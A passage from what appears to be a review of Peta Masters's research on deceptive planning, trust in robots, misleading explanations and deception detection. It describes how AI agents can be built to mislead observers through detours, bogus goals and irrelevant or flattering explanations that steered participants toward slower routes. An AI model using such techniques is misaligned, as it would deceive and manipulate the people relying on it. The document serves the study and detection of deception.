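After a quarter of the path, the participants identified the goal little better than chance. They were less accurate overall than the algorithm, even for the honest agent. After 75 per cent of the path, the deceptive agents still misled them on average, although the algorithm by then rated the real goal most likely. Early in the journey, participants also tended to misread the honest agent, presumably because they suspected a trick. With three possible goals, however, they were slightly more accurate at 75 per cent against the ambiguity model than against the honest agent.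 Liu and colleagues attributed that difference of under 3 percentage points to noise.

The study shows that a warning does not make people immune to this kind of deception. It can't show what effect the warning had, because every participant received it. The stakes were also low, at four dollars for about 11 minutes' work.

Lewis and Miller have since improved on the ambiguity model in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023). They found it inefficient to train and unusable where actions vary continuously, as with a steering angle. Their replacement acts deceptively during training, so it explores the situations a deceptive agent will meet. It was more deceptive than the earlier model and had lower path costs.

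### Deceptive plans for other tasks

The 2023 paper with Price, Ramon Fraga Pereira and Vered appeared after Masters had moved to King's, but it continues this line of work by extending deception to planning tasks in which an agent has to do more than travel. Price and colleagues used three such tasks: a grid with keys and padlocks, a robot hand stacking lettered blocks to spell words, and a delivery network of trucks and aeroplanes. Each had ten problems with three possible goals.

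Price and colleagues also changed the definition of a deceptive step. Masters and Sardina had counted a step as deceptive if it left the real goal tied with another. Under the new definition, a step is truthful if it could begin an optimal plan for the real goal from the agent's current state. A walker who goes six blocks north on the way to the pool therefore takes only truthful steps. The reasoning is that an observer who still considers the pool possible has not been deceived.

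The paper tests twelve methods against a baseline that goes to a bogus goal first. Some of the methods use landmarks, things that every successful plan for a goal must achieve, such as picking up a particular key. An agent can complete the landmarks of a bogus goal to suggest that this goal is the real one. Other methods take the agent through a state conveniently placed for several goals, so that the observer finds it hard to choose between them.

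Price and colleagues rate each plan by dividing the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that deception adds. If the walker makes the two-block detour east before going to the pool, two of the 14 steps are deceptive and four of the 14 blocks are extra, so the score is 0.5. On an open grid, every step away from the goal adds exactly two blocks, so a detour of any length scores 0.5. This probably explains why three methods, including the baseline, tied for the best grid score at 0.50.

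The score is more informative for deliveries. For these, Price and colleagues also ran a recogniser that infers what its own goal would be if it were taking the observed actions. They measured how much of each plan passed without the recogniser ranking the real goal first.

| Delivery plan | Average cost | Deception score | Real goal not ranked first | Seconds to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal plan | 13.7 | 0 | 44% | 0.6 |
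| Nearest bogus goal first (baseline) | 21.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 2.6 |
| Bogus goal with most shared landmarks first | 22.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 1.4 |
| Through a state between the real goal and the bogus goal nearest the start | 16.0 | 0.85 | 69% | 65.9 |

The route through an intermediate state scored highest because it took little effort to carry out, but it fooled the recogniser much less often than visiting a bogus goal did. Using landmarks made the program faster than the baseline but did not make its plans more deceptive by either measure. Across all three tasks, plans that took more effort to carry out tended to be more deceptive. Price and colleagues tested the methods only on algorithms, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for people.

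These planners also assumed that the observer would only watch. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) considered an observer who can act on a suspicion by obstructing the agent before it arrives.

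## Research at King's College London: trust, suspicion and detecting deception

### Complying with an unfamiliar robot

Masters had studied how to make an observer believe something false while at Melbourne, and at King's she began by asking why people believe machines at all. King's shared the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, the centre of a £33 million programme, with the universities of Southampton and Nottingham. Southampton describes the aim as systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". These are separate qualities, since people may rely on a bad machine or refuse to use a good one.

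Her first task was to improve how researchers measure trust. They typically invent a scenario for one experiment and never use it again, according to *TAS Benchmarks Library and Critical Review*, a project page from Horizon, a research institute at the University of Nottingham. Masters and Alan Chamberlain of Nottingham led a project to collect these scenarios in an online library, sorted by setting and by the aspect of trust each one tests. In *A Practical Taxonomy of TAS-related Usecase Scenarios* (2023), they and seven co-authors describe a disagreement about the library's purpose. The team wanted benchmarks that would work with many variables and in many settings, but prospective users expected the details and results of particular studies.

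Masters was also co-investigator with Sachini Weerawardhana on *Leap of Faith*, a project about people who receive instructions from a machine they have never encountered, as might happen in a search-and-rescue operation. The project looked at how relatable the machine seems, what assurance it gives that its instructions are correct, and who people think is behind it.

*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde et al., 2024), on which Masters is third author, reports three pilot studies that tested these factors using three scenarios. In the first, a fire alarm is sounding and a robot asks the participant to follow it to the assembly point. In the second, a robot asks for a driving licence or other ID and tells the participant to put it on the robot's back. In the third, a robot reports that a nearby cleaning robot has malfunctioned and asks the participant to unplug its internet cable.

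In one study, 46 people recruited at a university watched videos of a small box on wheels and a larger, semi-humanoid robot, then explained in interviews whether they would comply. In another, 50 people answered online, first without knowing who had deployed the robot and then assuming that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or a security guard, had deployed it.

| Scenario | Would comply: small robot, video | Would comply: semi-humanoid robot, video | Would comply: online, sender unknown | Would comply: online, sent by a specialist |
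|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 79% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| ID | 38% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| Cable | 88% | 66% | 32% | 44% |

The scenario affected people's answers more than the robot did. Weerawardhana and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two robots, but their percentages imply only about 15 answers per robot in each scenario, so gaps of 13 to 22 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The cable results also differ greatly between the two studies, which suggests that what people say they would do depends a lot on how researchers ask them.

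In the remaining study, 50 people rated different assurances. For the fire and the cable, simply repeating the instruction got the most top ratings. Many participants wanted a robot to be brief in an emergency. For the ID request, an explanation of how the robot had chosen whom to ask got the most top ratings. Saying that a colleague had already handed over their ID could backfire, and one participant called it "overly personal and creepy".

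Researchers often treat compliance as a measure of trust. In a well-known experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, people in a simulated fire followed a robot they had already seen go wrong, and many later authors cited this as a case of too much trust. Robinette's team had asked participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspected that this question suggested the idea of trust to participants, so they asked, "Why did you comply?" One participant did not know where else to go in the fire and answered, "my only option is to follow", a kind of answer that Weerawardhana and colleagues call typical.

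That person would be complying without necessarily trusting the robot. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue, following work by John Lee and Katrina See, that an act shows trust only if the person feels both at risk and free to refuse. In the fire, people face risk but feel they have little choice. They can refuse to unplug the cable, but few saw much danger in unplugging it. Only the ID request combines risk and choice, and most people refused it.

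Some participants also invented a reason for the robot to be there, such as checking that visitors were authorised, or judged it by robots they remembered from films. These are pilot studies of imagined behaviour, and none used a standard trust questionnaire, so they can't show how much of the compliance came from trust. They do show that the number of people who obey is a poor measure of trust.

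The paper ends with advice on designing robots that people will obey. It suggests that when safety depends on instant compliance, it may be expedient to pressure people so that they feel they have no choice. The authors leave the ethics for later work. Masters soon began studying the same kind of pressure as a tool of deception.

### Explanations that mislead

A common remedy for misplaced trust is to have a system explain its decisions. Much of the research on this, called explainable AI, draws on Tim Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things to one another. Miller found that people prefer selective explanations to complete ones. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, pay little attention to probabilities, and expect an explanation to be like a conversation. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who knows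 what people want from an explanation also knows how best to deceive them.

Their example is a shop owner who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. In their experiment, 50 people saw maps with several routes, each marked with a travel time, and chose one. An AI agent then recommended a route that suited its own interests and was usually slower, and the participants chose again. Each agent justified its recommendation in a different way:

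| Agent's explanation | How often it changed a participant's choice | Participants who would install it in their car |
|---|---|---|
| Long, truthful and irrelevant text about traffic lights, topography and so on | Over 43% | 40% |
| Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| General formulas for distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
| Friendly flattery about the driver's taste | 18% | 4% |

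Forty-four of the 50 participants (88 per cent) changed their minds at least once. This figure overstates how persuasive the agents were, because each person had several chances to do so. Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that followed their guidelines for honest design. It still recommended the wrong route, but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It changed participants' choices 10.7 per cent of the time.

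The difference between 10.7 and 43 per cent is better evidence that the explanations worked, though the ranked table also made the faster route easier to spot. The flattery and the formulas did only slightly better than the plain table. Some people may also have reasonably assumed that a navigation system that mentioned traffic lights had information about the traffic. But the text told them nothing about the route, which is the danger the paper describes.

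Masters and colleagues recommend that designers present only relevant information, let users make their own comparisons, avoid human-like touches, and make the full data behind a decision available on request. Where possible, they prefer systems to present information rather than make recommendations. Their agents misled people by design, but Tekkesinoglu's *When Explanations Deceive* (2026) extends the concern to explanations that mislead unintentionally because of technical limits, human biases or an organisation's priorities.

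### A detector that can be fooled

Masters's fellowship is about detecting such manipulation. The Royal Academy of Engineering's description limits the project to strategic deception, excluding accidents and white lies. She would start by formalising the methods that military strategists, advertisers and stage magicians use to fool people, and checking that they work. She would then build a goal-recognition system that draws the same conclusions as a human when it observes deceptive behaviour. Finally, a "behavioural deception filter" would run that system, examine how it reached its conclusions and remove the influence of anything that might have manipulated it.

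Suppose the walker from the railway station is going to the pool but makes the detour east. The human-like system concludes that the walker is going to the museum. The filter would find that this conclusion rests entirely on the two eastward blocks. Without them, the museum and the pool are equally likely, which is better than being wrong. But someone who really is going to the museum might walk the same two blocks. A filter that discards persuasive evidence whenever it could be a trick will also discard a lot of genuine evidence, so it needs some other way to tell the two apart.

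The Academy also says that in intelligence work, the human-like system would show analysts what an adversary hopes they will believe, as well as help them find out what the adversary really wants. The analysts could then pretend to have been fooled, which the Academy calls "deceiving the deceiver". The project is therefore meant to support deception as well as detect it.

In *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals* (2025), Masters, Gustav Kuhn, a psychologist who studies magic, and Paul Luff propose a framework for an AI system that can detect deception because it can itself be deceived. They compare deception to a crime that leaves forensic traces. These traces are often behaviour that exploits how the target forms beliefs.

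Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) continued this work with Tom Wallis and Peter McBurney in *Inside Deception*. They held a workshop for researchers in fields such as cybersecurity, marketing and psychology, who considered 21 factors that help deceivers. Five mainly conceal the truth, six create false beliefs, and ten provoke people into acting without thinking. The participants chose two to formalise: repeating a message through several channels, and creating a sense of urgency or scarcity.

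Repetition works even on people who have reason to doubt the message. Before D-Day, the Allies used dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and double agents to give the Germans the same false idea of where the landings would be. Psychologists have also found that repeating a claim makes it feel truer, even if it is blatantly false or comes from a source with little credibility. The workshop's most promising measure of this effect combines the number of messages, their timing and the number of channels:

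impact = (variance of sending times × messages² × channels) / time from first message to last

This formula does not fit the evidence in the same paper. If time is in hours, two messages sent an hour apart on one channel score 1, and two sent ten hours apart score 10. The score keeps rising with the gap, but in the experiments spacing stopped helping after about 16 intervening items. Two, four and eight evenly spaced messages within one hour score 1, 2.2 and 6.9, so extra messages count for more and more. In the experiments, however, the second exposure had the largest effect and later ones added less. The logarithmic boost for repetition that the paper proposes elsewhere would fit better.

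The urgency formula has more support. It comes from earlier research that compared three models of time pressure in a study of 197 people:

time pressure = J × (time required − time available) / time required

J only converts the result to the scale people use for their ratings. If a buyer needs an hour to compare products and a seller says the offer ends in 15 minutes, the buyer is 45 minutes short and the fraction is 45/60, or 0.75. Replacing time with quantity gives a measure of scarcity. The pressure depends on how much time the buyer thinks there is, so the seller can create it by inventing a deadline. The paper suggests looking for phrases such as "only one left" and for contradictions, such as empty shelves when the product is known to be available. Wearable devices might also detect stress.

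An honest fire warning is also urgent, and people may hear it from several sources, so checking for contradictions matters more than detecting pressure. But that check requires reliable knowledge of the real situation. Masters and her co-authors have so far only proposed the detector, which they describe as a "digital twin" of a fallible person that can warn when someone may be deceiving it. They report formulas and candidate signals, but no working system or detection results.

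### What people find suspicious

A detector also needs examples to learn from, and few datasets show suspicious behaviour before a crime takes place. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), Masters and Gallagher, with Gal Kaminka and Mor Vered, set out to create such data for training both security staff and machine-learning systems. They treat suspicion as something in the observer's mind, which arises when the observer is unsure of an agent's motive and fears it may be harmful. Their model marks some possible goals as "risky".

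Suppose the observer at the upstairs window is worried about a theft from the museum. The paper defines three kinds of behaviour that might look suspicious:

- **Obfuscation** keeps a risky goal about as probable as some other goal. The walker might stay on streets that lead equally well to the museum and the pool.
- **Loitering** is aimless behaviour close to a risky goal, at about its radius of maximum probability. The walker might pace up and down a few blocks from the museum.
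- **Deception** makes some other goal at least as probable as the real one. The walker might set off for the museum but keep turning away towards other places.

The definitions overlap, since an exact tie between the real goal and another counts as both obfuscation and deception. The difference was clearer in the experiment because the deceptive agents made repeated detours. The researchers generated the behaviour with planning software and, where necessary, used goal recognition to check that it fitted the definitions.

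Thirty people each watched 15 short videos, which gave 430 valid judgements. The videos showed warehouse robots that might steal boxes, hospital robots that might sabotage MRI scanners, and deliveries of chemicals that could make explosives if all three types arrived at the same place. Viewers could press "Suspicious" and then "Stop", or press "Safe" to end the video. As baselines, some agents went directly to a safe goal and others to a dangerous one.

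| Behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before "Suspicious" | Average distance from nearest risky goal at that point | Average actions from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to safe goal | 23% | 12.6% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Direct to dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
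| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Masters and colleagues say in their abstract that the generated behaviour was significantly more suspicious than the baselines. That is true of the safe baseline, but viewers flagged agents heading directly for a dangerous goal most often. Viewers were slower to suspect agents that used obfuscation or deception, letting them get about three steps closer to a risky goal before pressing the button.

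Viewers remained suspicious of loitering for the longest. The period between the two button presses took up about 26 per cent of the whole plan, compared with about 10 per cent for deception. This was partly because the researchers had the loiterer spend a fixed number of moves near the goal, while the obfuscating and deceptive agents went directly to it once they were that close. Viewers therefore had longer to watch a loiterer before they had to decide. The results varied widely between trials, and viewers stopped loiterers sooner in the delivery videos, perhaps because there was too much going on.

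The experiment can't measure how often people would wrongly suspect someone who only looks odd, which matters for surveillance. Every agent that loitered or took detours was heading for a dangerous goal, and the instructions warned viewers that some agents might be malicious. The experiment included no innocent cases of such behaviour, such as a lost visitor or a robot waiting for a door to open. Even agents going directly to a safe goal aroused suspicion in nearly a quarter of trials. The team plans to build a system that recognises suspicious behaviour, which will need innocent examples of loitering and detours.

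### Public views on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Masters said it was in the interests of leading developers to "overclaim on the capabilities of their products" while hyping the dangers, so that they would stay in control of future decisions. She called misinformation and disinformation the biggest current threat from AI, but saw an even greater danger that companies with obvious vested interests would pretend that only they could protect the public.

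Masters named no products when she accused developers of overclaiming, so her claim is hard to check. On the same page, Mercedes Bunz, a professor of digital culture, called the performance of AI systems impressive but said that all of them can suddenly fail in ways that are hard to explain. If so, a company could report its best results accurately and still make a system seem more dependable than it is.

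Independent scientists warned about the dangers of AI, as did companies with something to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Later that month Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

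Masters's point about motive is harder to test. A company can benefit from a true warning, so its vested interest is a reason to check the warning rather than dismiss it. Others quoted on the King's College London page disagreed about who gained from the summit. Raquel Iniesta, who works on statistical learning for medicine, welcomed the agreement to test advanced models before release, the new UK safety institute and the proposal for an independent international panel. Such bodies could take some decisions away from the companies. Bunz was closer to Masters's view and complained that Britain was leaving businesses to do work that government should do.

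Masters's later experiment with route recommendations partly supports her concern about misinformation, because the agents changed people's choices with essentially empty explanations. But it doesn't show that misinformation is a bigger threat than the others. Bunz pointed to a different kind of harm, in which an algorithm used by the exam regulator Ofqual lowered the grades of disadvantaged students. Masters was also ranking the threats of 2023, when AI systems could do much less.

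In her statement for the IFAAMAS board election, Masters returned to misinformation as a public concern and said she was particularly interested in unintended consequences. She also called for more work on AI agents and on methods that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. She expects autonomous agents to be "the way of the future" and argues that the research community should be more diverse because these agents must be able to represent everyone.
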